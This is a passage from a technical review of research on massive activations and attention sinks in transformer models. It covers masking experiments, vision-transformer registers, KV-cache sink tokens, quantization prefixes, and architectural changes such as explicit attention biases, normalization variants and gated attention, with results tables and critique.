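Mean replacement keeps the constant that training produced. Shi and colleagues changed that constant in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, and some scores improved. They reasoned that the first token's nearly fixed direction makes attention too rigid, and that loosening it would let attention respond better to the text.

Their method, WeMask, sets part of the first token's vector to zero as it enters attention. It selects dimensions by the learned gains of the RMSNorm step that precedes attention. If $w_j$ is the gain for dimension $j$, and $S$ is the set of dimensions with the largest $|w_j|$, the edited vector is

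$$\tilde h_{0,j} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \in S, \\ h_{0,j} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The mask rate is the fraction of all dimensions that are in $S$. For tests of general knowledge, the researchers applied the mask in every layer after massive activations emerge. For tests of mathematics and safety, they applied it only at the first layer where these activations emerge, because they feared that masking many layers would disrupt precise intermediate steps.

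Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned to follow instructions. In one version, the mask was applied only when testing the finished model, and in another it was also applied during fine-tuning. The scores are averages over five sets of questions, on which random guessing would give about 34%.

| Mask rate | Mask added only at testing | Mask also used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43% | 64.43% |
| 0.1 | 64.91% | 64.92% |
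| 0.3 | 64.88% | 64.73% |
| 0.5 | 64.74% | 64.76% |
| 0.7 | 64.63% | 64.88% |
| 1.0 | 37.89% | 62.24% |

Partial masking improved the average by at most half a percentage point. When the mask was added only at testing, at a rate of 0.1, the largest gain on a single test was 0.85 points on ARC-Challenge, or about ten of its 1,172 questions. Shi and colleagues ran each test three times with different random seeds, but many scores were identical across runs, so the small spreads they report don't measure the uncertainty from the limited number of questions.

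The improvement also depends on the model. The next table gives averages of the paper's individual scores on five tests. One of the five tests is different for Qwen3-4B than for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | No mask | Mask added only at testing | Mask also used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.74% | 72.92% | 73.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.18% | 63.87% | 64.58% |

Adding the mask to the trained Llama model lowered all five scores slightly. Fine-tuning with the mask raised the average score but lowered the scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and on PIQA.

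Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, rose from 20.26% to 22.08% at a mask rate of 0.7. Gains on competition problems were within the variation between runs. The largest improvement was on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests that sound dangerous. That score rose from 66.22% to 79.78% when the mask covered the whole vector. However, the same mask lowered the score on Math500, another math test, from 43.00% to 38.33%.

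Attention maps showed a weaker sink with the mask, and Shi and colleagues concluded that weakening the sink moderately helps but removing it completely hurts. The fall to 37.89% supports the claim that complete removal hurts. The XSTest result doesn't contradict that claim, because the mask covered only one layer and sinks could remain in others. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned with gated attention, a change to the attention block that suppresses sinks. This lowered the average over five tests by about 3 points in Qwen3-4B and 6 points in Qwen3-8B, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But gating was designed for training a model from the start, so adding it during fine-tuning may disrupt more than the sink.

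The interpretation depends on which dimensions the mask removes. The researchers compared three ways of choosing these dimensions in Qwen3-4B, using the mask rate that had worked best for WeMask on each test.

| Dimensions set to zero | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30% | 86.69% | 65.15% |
| Random | 56.02% | 57.52% | 53.67% |
| Largest activations | 49.24% | 29.10% | 51.14% |
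| Largest gains (WeMask) | 81.03% | 87.54% | 64.63% |

(The paper gives the unmasked StrategyQA score as 64.15% elsewhere, so it is unclear whether WeMask raised or lowered it.)

Removing the largest activations reduced the model almost to guessing, much as zeroing did in LLaMA-2, but WeMask could remove 70% of all dimensions without lowering the average score. The most likely explanation is that the massive activations have small gains, so WeMask doesn't remove them until the masking rate approaches 1.0. The damage from random masks fits this explanation, since a random choice will sometimes include the massive activations. Shi and colleagues don't report where these activations rank by gain, which is the evidence needed to confirm or refute it.

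If the mask does spare the massive activations, its effect on the first token is the opposite of the one described. It removes ordinary entries, which differ from word to word, and keeps the nearly constant ones. The input to attention would become more uniform across texts, and the sink would weaken because the key changed, not because it became more flexible.

Causal attention is a further reason to doubt that the mask makes the first token respond to context. The first token can't attend to later tokens, so its vector depends only on the first word, with or without the mask. For each first word, WeMask can replace one fixed vector with another, but it can't make the vector adapt to the rest of the text. Any improvement must come from later tokens responding to a different fixed key and value.

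The results therefore don't contradict the idea of a fixed bias, but they suggest that the constant from pretraining isn't the best one for every later use. This is unsurprising, because it was learned together with all the other weights for next-token prediction over a huge range of text, while the tests measure answers to a few kinds of question after fine-tuning. Li and Janson's optimal constants also depend on the task. A direct check would be to average the masked vector over many texts and use that average every time. If the improvement remained, a better constant would fully explain it.

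The model's dependence on the constant can also weaken with further training. Masking the whole vector lowered performance by 26.5 points when the mask was applied only at testing, but by 2.2 points when the model was fine-tuned with the mask in place. Fine-tuning changed the model's other weights, so they could compensate for most of what the first token no longer supplied.

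## Replacing whole tokens and cached states with constants

Mean replacement holds a spike token's massive activations constant but lets its other entries vary. Researchers have also held constant everything about a spike token that can affect other tokens. They replaced its whole vector with its mean in vision models, and in language models they swapped the token for another or reused its stored keys and values.

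### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers also develop a few tokens with unusually long vectors. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied them in DINOv2, a family of image models. In the largest version, about 2.4% of image patches had output vectors longer than 150, while most had vectors shorter than 100. These patches closely resembled their neighbours, so the model could discard their content and lose little information. The team proposed that the model uses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

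They then trained models with registers, which are extra learned input tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. The long vectors disappeared from the patches and appeared on the registers.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues interpreted registers as biases. The largest DINOv2 model with registers has four of them, and they found massive activations only on register 3. In the last layer, this register also received most of the attention from the [CLS] token, which gathers information for classifying the image. To test this interpretation, they replaced all the features of all four registers at the output of every layer with averages over 10,000 ImageNet training images. They then measured accuracy on ImageNet.

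| DINOv2 model with four registers | Original | Registers fixed to their means |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, and in one model it rose. The edit is much broader than the one in the CLIP experiment, which changed two activations at one layer. The registers' other entries can't carry information about the image, because they are fixed too, and later layers can't restore what the edit removed. Registers also have preset positions, so their location carries no information about the image.

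With fixed registers, each attention head computes the same register keys and values for every image. The edited model is therefore exactly a transformer with explicit attention biases, and it classifies ImageNet about as well as the original. As with CLIP, causal attention can't explain this result.

However, the registers are not constant before the edit. Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify types of aircraft from a single token's output vector. In a model with one register, accuracy was 71.1% using the register, 14.5% using an ordinary patch and 85.2% using the [CLS] token. Registers must therefore contain a lot of information about what an image shows, which contradicts Mingjie Sun and colleagues' statement that registers learn values independent of the input.

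Both results can be correct because a register can contain information that a classifier can find but the rest of the network doesn't need. The [CLS] token can collect the same information directly from the patches. Normalization may also make the variation in a register with massive activations too small to affect attention much, but a classifier trained on the register can give the small entries large weights.

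The experiment supports the bias interpretation only for ImageNet classification. It did not cover the aircraft images, where fine details matter, or tasks such as segmentation, which assigns a label to each part of an image. It also did not test the models with the registers set to zero, so it doesn't show how much they depend on the constant.

Some models use registers to carry information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that processes several images together and uses registers to exchange global information between them. The paper keeps the registers because they are useful for later tasks. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) also includes registers among the inputs to image classifiers. Fixing registers to their means would remove any input-specific information that these uses depend on.

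Another approach, similar to the resampling described earlier, replaces one image's spike tokens with those of another image. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) reports that sink tokens from the middle layers are very similar across images. Its method stores the keys and values of tokens with large activations from reference images. When the model processes a new image, the method inserts these stored keys and values and deletes the new image's own sink tokens.

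*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons and finds that registers added only at test time work about as well as trained ones. The network can apparently write the values it needs into a token that was absent during training.

### Removing or replacing the first tokens of a text

Language models cache the keys and values of earlier tokens as they generate text. Earlier tokens affect later ones only through this cache, so setting a token's cached keys and values to constants fixes its entire influence on the rest of the text.

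A cache that keeps only the most recent tokens saves memory but eventually loses the attention sink. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect in LLaMA2-13B, using a 1,024-token cache on a 65,000-token book. They compared this cache with one that always kept the book's first four tokens and another that kept four line breaks in their place.

| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 recent tokens | 5,158.07 |
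| First four tokens and 1,020 recent tokens | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks and 1,020 recent tokens | 5.60 |

Dropping the first tokens raised the loss by about 6.9 nats per token, and putting four line breaks in their place reduced the increase to 0.04 nats. Zeroing two massive activations in the same model did similar damage, giving a perplexity of 4,759 on books from the same collection. The comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different texts and lengths, but both edits leave later tokens without the usual key and value.

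The original first four tokens are already constant, since every later prediction in the book uses the same four. Replacing them with line breaks shows that the model barely needs those particular tokens. This changes much more than mean replacement does, because it removes the identity of the first word as well as the variation in its massive activations. But the model still computes the states of the line breaks in the usual way, so the first line break can still become a spike token.

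The oldest token left in an ordinary cache doesn't become a sink because its keys and values were computed in the middle of the text, where it could attend to many earlier tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that recomputing the recent tokens from scratch at every step was slow but kept predictions good. Recomputation works because the first token in the window can then attend only to itself, so it can develop massive activations.

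They also varied how many of the first tokens they kept in the cache. This test used 400,000 tokens of text, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for LLaMA2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

| First tokens kept | LLaMA2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |

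A single token is enough for three of the models. In LLaMA2-7B, one token removes about 96% of the added loss, but perplexity keeps falling with up to four. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to training texts that did not all begin with the same token, which led the model to use several early tokens as sinks. The second spike token in LLaMA2-7B may also contribute if it is among the first few. Falcon-7B degrades much less than LLaMA2-7B without its first tokens, as it did with zeroing.

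Keeping the first tokens in the cache also works for question answering. Xiao and colleagues joined the ARC-Easy questions into one long stream and gave it to the chat version of LLaMA2-13B. Accuracy was 0.25% with only recent tokens in the cache and 80.89% when the first four tokens were also kept. Those four tokens came from the start of the stream, so they had no connection to most of the questions.

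### Fixed prefixes in quantized models

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A simple version divides each number by a step size $s$ and rounds the result to an integer:

$$x_{\text{int}} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max(x) - \min(x)}{2^N - 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. Very large values force a large step. In layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ contains values above 1,500. If the numbers ranged from 0 to 1,500, an 8-bit step would be about 5.9, and everything below about 2.9 would round to zero. Giving each token its own step protects the ordinary tokens, but a single step chosen in advance for all tokens is faster.

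One remedy is to calculate the spike token's keys and values before quantizing the model. *IntactKV* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) runs the full-precision model on the BOS token once, stores its keys and values, and gives them to the quantized model as a prefix. Simple rounding of LLaMA2-7B's weights to 3 bits raised perplexity on C4 from 7.28 to 8.97. Using the stored keys and values for this one token lowered it to 8.61, reversing about a fifth of the increase.

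This improvement shows that errors in the BOS token's keys and values spread to many predictions. It doesn't show that the model tolerates a constant in place of a variable token, because these keys and values were already constant. Under causal attention they are the same whatever follows the BOS token, so storing them changes nothing in the full-precision model. The model does tolerate some error in the stored states, since Liu and colleagues could also round them to fewer bits with little loss of accuracy.

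A prefix can also replace spike tokens that would otherwise form in the text. In *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, Son, Park and colleagues (2024) searched the vocabulary for a short sequence that made the tokens after it easier to quantize. They added one token at a time and stopped when the next one no longer halved the quantization error. They then trained the prefix's keys and values to reduce both prediction loss and quantization error, without changing the model's weights.

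The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 with 8-bit weights and activations and a single step size set in advance.

| Model | Not quantized | Quantized | Quantized with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 9,250.33 | 5.98 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.13 | 9,759.46 | 7.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 85.51 | 5.84 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.45 | 11.00 |
| BLOOM-7B | 11.37 | 11.93 | 11.50 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the prefix reduced the largest activation entering the last block from 2,461 to 26, while the median stayed at about 0.2. Most of the attention moved to the prefix, and the attention sinks on other tokens disappeared. The model still predicted well, even though the text no longer contained massive activations and the prefix supplied only keys and values. This supports the idea that later tokens need the constant keys and values that massive activations normally produce, rather than the large activations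 themselves.

Quantization makes it harder to judge whether the prefix is a perfect substitute, because the remaining gap could come from rounding. Using a separate step size for each token causes less rounding error and largely avoids this problem. In that setting, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity was 5.47 with quantization alone and 5.37 with the prefix added. The prefix therefore did no measurable harm, but it was also trained to improve predictions, so it may have done more than replace the usual sink.

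Most of the benefit came from the untrained prefix, which consists of a few well-chosen ordinary tokens. In LLaMA3-8B, quantization with one step size, recalculated for each input, lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 68.83% to 58.94%. Adding the untrained prefix raised it to 67.78%, and the two training steps together added less than one percentage point.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PrefixQuant*, replaced the long search with a simple count. They identified outlier tokens, whose largest activation is more than 64 times that of a typical token, and built a prefix from the ones that occurred most often. For LLaMA2-7B it consists of a period, a newline and the BOS token. They computed the prefix's keys $k'$ and values $v'$ once in full precision and used them in every later attention calculation:

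$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\; k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}.$$

Mingjie Sun and colleagues use the same formula for explicit attention biases, but here $k'$ and $v'$ come from real tokens in an already trained model.

In LLaMA2-7B, the prefix confined outlier tokens to the first two positions. This makes sense because the prefix supplies both of the model's usual spike tokens. Their positions are now fixed and can't carry information about the text, whereas under mean replacement they could.

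Chen and colleagues tested the steps of their method separately on LLaMA3-8B, where the prefix is only the BOS token. They quantized the model's weights, activations and cached states to 4 bits. With step sizes set in advance, the prefix lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 141.02 to 7.93, compared with 6.14 for the unquantized model. With step sizes calculated for each token, it lowered perplexity from 11.70 to 7.53. The team measured these figures before fine-tuning the model, so fine-tuning did not cause the improvement.

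### Where a fixed token falls short

Protecting the same positions in every text is less reliable than adding a prefix, because spike tokens can form elsewhere. Plots in *KVSink* (2025) show sinks in LLaMA2-7B at positions 0 and 14 for one prompt, and at 0 and 4 for another. Preserving only the first four tokens (positions 0 to 3) would miss the second sink in both prompts. *KVSink* therefore identifies sinks by their extreme values in a particular feature dimension.

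*Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) also identifies such tokens as the model generates text. Its method keeps their keys and values in full precision in a separate pool, and fills their places in the group to be quantized with averages over all tokens. The averages only make the other tokens easier to quantize. Attention still uses the original states from the pool, so the method is not evidence that a mean can adequately replace them.

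Training a prefix for a quantized model can also produce a different prefix from the original. Liu and colleagues adjusted the stored keys and values of Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, to compensate for errors in its 3-bit weights. One quantized version of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 5.17 out of 10 in conversations graded by GPT-4. Using the exact stored states raised the score to 5.34, and adjusting them raised it to 5.44. The unquantized model scored 5.52. However, adjustment lowered the score of one 7-billion-parameter version from 4.94 to 4.85, and the test has only 80 questions.

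For these chat models, the stored prefix was the whole system prompt, the instructions at the start of every conversation. Vicuna-7B's system prompt has 34 tokens, whose keys and values are the same in every conversation. Replacing the prompt with 34 line breaks would probably preserve an attention sink, but the model would lose its instructions.

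## Training models that do not need massive activations

If massive activations are a makeshift attention bias, a model trained from the start with an explicit one should not develop them. Mingjie Sun and colleagues confirmed this in a small GPT-2, but Owen and colleagues later trained a larger model with such a bias, and it developed them anyway. Other teams changed the normalization or added gates to the attention heads, and their results help show which of the mechanisms a network uses are necessary.

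### A learned key and value in every head

Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave each attention head an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$. The attention formula is the one that PrefixQuant uses for its stored prefix, but here $k'$ and $v'$ are parameters that the model learns during training. Each token can therefore attend to one item that is not part of the text. If token $i$ has a score of $s_j$ with token $j$ and a score of $s'$ with the extra key, the head's output is

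$$o_i = \frac{e^{s'}\,v' + \sum_{j\le i} e^{s_j}\,v_j}{e^{s'} + \sum_{j\le i} e^{s_j}}.$$

The pair $k'$ and $v'$ can do what the constant key and value of a spike token do in LLaMA-2, without repurposing a token. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 64 numbers in each key and value, so the biases add only 18,432 parameters to about 124 million.

The team trained three small GPT-2 models. One was standard, one had a learned sink token at the start of every input, and one had explicit attention biases. All three performed equally well at the end of training, but only the model with explicit biases had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer.

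The model with the sink token still developed massive activations, even though each head could compute a key and value from that token that stayed the same in every text. This is probably because all heads must derive their keys and values from the token's single hidden state, while explicit biases give each head its own key and value. Massive activations may help one hidden state supply many heads with keys that stand out and values that do little harm.

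### A larger model that kept its massive activations

Owen and colleagues repeated the test with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 50 billion tokens. The explicit bias again greatly reduced the largest activations. Throughout training, however, the model with the bias scored lower than the standard one on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, so models with similar losses can still differ in ability.

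They then trained LLaMA-1B, a Llama-type model with about 1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens and compared the explicit bias with two other changes. Target Variance Rescaling (TVR) rescales the weights during training to keep their variance near a chosen target. Dynamic Tanh replaces each normalization step with a bounded function that acts on each entry separately. Accuracy is averaged over seven tasks.

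| LLaMA-1B | Largest activation | Median | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Explicit bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Explicit bias and TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh and TVR | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

The explicit bias did not shrink the largest activation. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points, mostly because of drops on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions (39.2% to 35.5%), and HellaSwag (52.5% to 50.3%). Accuracy rose slightly on three other tasks. The paper does not report how much accuracy varies between repeated training runs, so an average difference of this size could be due to chance.

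In the model with the bias, the largest activation is only about 490 times the median, so it would fail the strict test for a massive activation if both numbers come from the same layer. This probably makes little difference to what later blocks receive. If the other 2,047 entries of the hidden state follow a bell curve with a median magnitude of 3.1, their combined length is about 208. The largest activation, 1,512, would still supply 98% of the vector's squared length, and RMSNorm would still shrink everything else.

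Attention maps show that the two models used the bias differently. In GPT-2, the extra key attracted a large share of attention across the layers. In LLaMA-1B, it did so only from layer 3 to layer 6, after which attention returned to the BOS token. Owen and colleagues do not explain the difference. The BOS token alone can't account for it, since they trained both models with one at the start of every document.

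TVR reduced the largest activation to a sixth of its original size and gave the best accuracy. This makes sense if massive activations depend on a few unusually large weights, as they do in the feed-forward blocks of LLaMA2-7B. With TVR alone, the largest activation was still more than 1,000 times the median. Adding either the explicit bias or Dynamic Tanh brought it below that threshold. But the bias reduced the largest activation only from 235 to 158, and accuracy was half a point lower than with TVR alone. Attention remained concentrated on a few tokens or on the extra key in all six models.

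### Key or value?

Like a spike token, an explicit bias both adds a constant vector to a head's output and shrinks the contribution of every other token. Gu and colleagues separated the two effects by training models whose bias had only one of them. One version had a learned key whose value was fixed at zero. Another used ordinary attention and added a learned constant to each head's output.

The table shows how many heads gave more than 30% of their attention, on average, to the first token of the text or to the added token or key.

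| Addition to the model | Sink on the addition | Sink on the first token | Massive activations | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | Yes | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | Yes, on the sink token | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | No | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | No | 3.72 |
| Constant added to the output | – | 17.53% | Yes | 3.73 |

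The constant added to the output is the closest equivalent to the bias in a linear layer, but it left the sink on the first token and did not remove the massive activations. The learned key with a value of zero eliminated both, even though it adds no vector to the output. These models therefore needed a position that could receive attention but did not need a constant vector in the output.

A short calculation shows what such a key does. With $v' = 0$, the head's output is the ordinary attention output $u_i$ multiplied by a number between 0 and 1:

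$$o_i = (1-m_i)\,u_i, \qquad 1-m_i = \sigma\!\left(\ln\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_j} - s'\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the share of attention on the extra key. The key is a fixed parameter, but the factor $1-m_i$ is a gate that depends on the input. It opens when the query matches something in the text and closes when it doesn't. In the earlier toy example, a sink had a score of 2 and 100 ordinary tokens had scores of −3, which gives a gate of 0.40. If one ordinary token matches the query and its score rises to 2, the gate rises to 0.63.

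Gu and colleagues also tried fixed values other than zero, using vectors whose only non-zero entry was the first. With a vector of length 1, 70.03% of heads still had a sink on the extra key. That share fell to 44.43% with a length of 5 and 1.51% with a length of 20, where the share of heads with a sink on the first token rose to 25.88%. Massive activations also came back as the fixed value grew longer. Attending to the extra key adds its value to the head's output, so when that value was long, the models went back to forming a sink on the first token. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.73.

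Sharing one learned key and value among heads also tended to move the sink back to the first token. Sharing only a key, with its value set to zero, had less effect. This supports the explanation above for the sink token, because a value that suits one head may harm another.

The team also removed the reason for a sink. In sigmoid attention, each weight depends on its own score alone:

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i}\sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right)v_j.$$

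In sigmoid attention, the weights don't have to sum to one, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. The share of heads with a first-token sink fell to 0.44%, the massive activations disappeared, and the loss was 3.70. Dividing the weights by their sum raised the share of heads with a sink to 30.24%. At 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention without this division still had no massive activations, but its loss was slightly higher than softmax attention's (3.10 compared with 3.07).

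None of this explains the LLaMA-1B result, where the bias included a learned key and its value could shrink towards zero. Gu and colleagues tested their key and value biases only in smaller models. A suitable bias can make massive activations unnecessary, but training sometimes still produces them.

### Changing the normalization

Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-type models with about 7 billion parameters, changing one part of the design at a time. The paper gives the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but its table of settings lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, or 10 billion in total. The standard model had a perplexity of 10.1 on web text and a largest activation of 3,818. Its sink ratio, measured on 64-token texts, was 46.0%. This ratio is the share of heads that give more than 30% of their attention to one early token.

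They tried three changes to the normalization. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm to the output of each block:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))\big).$$

A variant of this design normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side. The remaining model used Dynamic Tanh.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
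| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three changes greatly reduced the largest activation without raising perplexity, and the sinks remained. A value of 520 or 153 may still count as massive, depending on the median, which the paper doesn't report.

In the standard design, a single block can add thousands to one dimension of the hidden state. Sandwich normalization limits how much each block can add. Without learned gains, no entry of an update can exceed 64 in these models, so at least nine blocks would have to add to the same dimension for it to reach 520.

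Learned gains can lift this limit. Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3 models also normalize the output of each block, yet they have massive activations. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced Gemma-3's extreme values to the output normalization.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues take the value of 92 in the variant as confirmation that massive activations mainly serve queries and keys. But activations could also stay small because this variant doesn't normalize the input to the values and the feed-forward blocks. A very large activation would enter them at full size, so training would strongly favor small activations, whatever their purpose.

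Dynamic Tanh removes the benefit of a massive activation. In RMSNorm, one huge entry makes all the others tiny. The tanh function squeezes each entry separately into the range from −1 to 1, so an entry of 2,557 gives almost the same output as an entry of 5 and leaves its neighbours unchanged. The model still used the first token as a sink, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that it marked that token in another way.

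Owen and colleagues also saw attention stay concentrated in LLaMA-1B with Dynamic Tanh, though less strongly than before. They think this challenges the idea that normalization gives spike tokens their distinctive keys. But the two papers are compatible if a network can produce a distinctive key in several ways and RMSNorm merely makes massive activations a convenient way to do it.

Moving the normalization does not necessarily eliminate massive activations. Gu and colleagues trained a model that normalizes after adding each update, like the original transformer. Its hidden states had no massive activations, but the vectors just before each normalization did, and 13.54% of heads had a first-token sink.

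Other training choices changed the size of massive activations without a matching change in the sinks. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. With twice as many training tokens, the largest activation halved to 1,848 and the sink ratio rose to 63.3%. This fits how RMSNorm works, because once massive activations dominate a vector, making them larger barely changes its direction.

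Massive activations do not require gated feed-forward blocks either. In a model with ordinary two-layer blocks, the largest activation reached 3,369. When the feed-forward blocks were replaced with single linear layers or with more attention, the largest activations were still 688 and 637, though they built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

### Gates that depend on the input

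The same team tested whether a model still develops sinks when it has another way to turn heads down. They followed Qiu and colleagues, whose 2025 paper on gated attention introduced several such gates. A per-head gate multiplies the output of head $n$ at token $i$ by a number:

$$\tilde o_i^{(n)} = g_i^{(n)}\, o_i^{(n)}.$$

In the conditional version, the model computes the gate $g_i^{(n)}$ from the current hidden state of token $i$. In the fixed version, $g^{(n)}$ is a learned constant. Other versions have a separate gate for every channel of a head, or one gate for all the heads at a token. There are also versions whose gates depend only on a token's position or its original embedding.

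| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state, per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state, per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Fixed, per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Fixed, one for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
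| Position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

A gate on each head removed most of the sinks, but only if it could respond to the current hidden state. Fixed gates left the sink ratio almost as high as before. This is what we should expect from the algebra, because a head's output matrix $W_O^{(n)}$ can absorb a constant factor:

$$\big(g^{(n)} o_i^{(n)}\big)\, W_O^{(n)} = o_i^{(n)}\, \big(g^{(n)} W_O^{(n)}\big).$$

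A fixed gate therefore doesn't let the network compute any new function. Every standard transformer can already make a head permanently weaker, and standard transformers still develop sinks. They have no direct way to vary a head's strength from token to token.

The result for a single gate shared by all heads supports the same conclusion. This gate can reduce the output of the whole attention block at a token, but it can't turn off one head and leave another on, and 31.2% of heads still had attention sinks. The largest activation fell to 316, so sinks again remained after the massive activations had lost most of their size.

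Fixed gates also halved the largest activation, even though they don't let the network compute anything new. Rewriting a network in an equivalent form can change how it trains, and this effect may explain some of the reduction from conditional gates. It can't explain the whole drop from about 1,900 to below 210, or the loss of the sinks.

As mentioned earlier, Qiu and colleagues found that a gate on the values removed massive activations but left sinks in place. A gate on a value depends on the token that supplies the value. It can suppress a sink's value for all later tokens, but it can't turn the head off for some of them and leave it on for others, so the model still needed the sink for that. A gate on the head's output depends on the token that is reading, so it can turn the head off for individual tokens without a sink.

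### Are sinks a tool for short contexts?

Shangwen Sun and colleagues propose a more specific use for these gates. Many sink heads attend mainly to nearby tokens, and a sink could let such a head ignore distant text when nothing nearby is relevant. To test this, they changed which positions in a text counted towards the training loss.

| Positions that counted | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
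|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Sinks were common whenever early positions counted and rare otherwise. The researchers conclude that most sinks exist to support prediction from short contexts.

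The way the sink ratio was measured weakens this conclusion. The ratio comes from texts of 64 tokens, but four of these models were trained with no loss on their predictions at the first thousand or more positions. These four may have sinks at position 3,000, which a 64-token text is too short to show. Measuring the attention of later tokens would show whether they do.

The massive activations are harder to dismiss, because in three of the four models they were eight to eleven times larger than in the standard model. If the low sink ratios are correct, massive activations can be very large without producing many sinks. But if sinks do occur further into the text, massive activations may have played much the same role in these models as in LLaMA-2.

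### What remains of the fixed-bias reading

In Gu and colleagues' models, a key with no value replaces the sink, but a constant vector in the output does not. In the 7-billion-parameter models, a gate replaces the sink only when the gate responds to the input. Both results favour the view that a sink is mainly a gate, and that the amount of attention on it carries information about the current token and its context.

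The gate still needs a constant key, because a query could not reliably turn the head off if the sink's key varied unpredictably. The score $s'$ in the formula for $1-m_i$ is useful because the same key is available at every token in every text. Massive activations supply this key in LLaMA-2, and an explicit bias supplies it in the small GPT-2. The original comparison with a bias therefore holds for the key and for a value that stays small and predictable, but not for the total contribution to the output, which differs between tokens.

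*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* similarly distinguishes massive activations, which act as implicit parameters across the whole network, from sinks, which adjust the output of individual heads. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the version the team presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps this distinction.

This also explains why replacing massive activations with their mean is harmless even if attention sinks are gates. The replacement fixes the sink's key and value at their usual settings, but each query can still attend to the sink more or less, so the gate still works.

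### Dependence is not need

Results from the trained models seem to conflict with the original experiment. Zeroing two activations raised the loss of LLaMA2-13B by about 7 nats per token, while models trained with the normalization and gating changes had much smaller activations and perplexities from 9.8 to 10.2, a difference in loss of only 0.04 nats per token.

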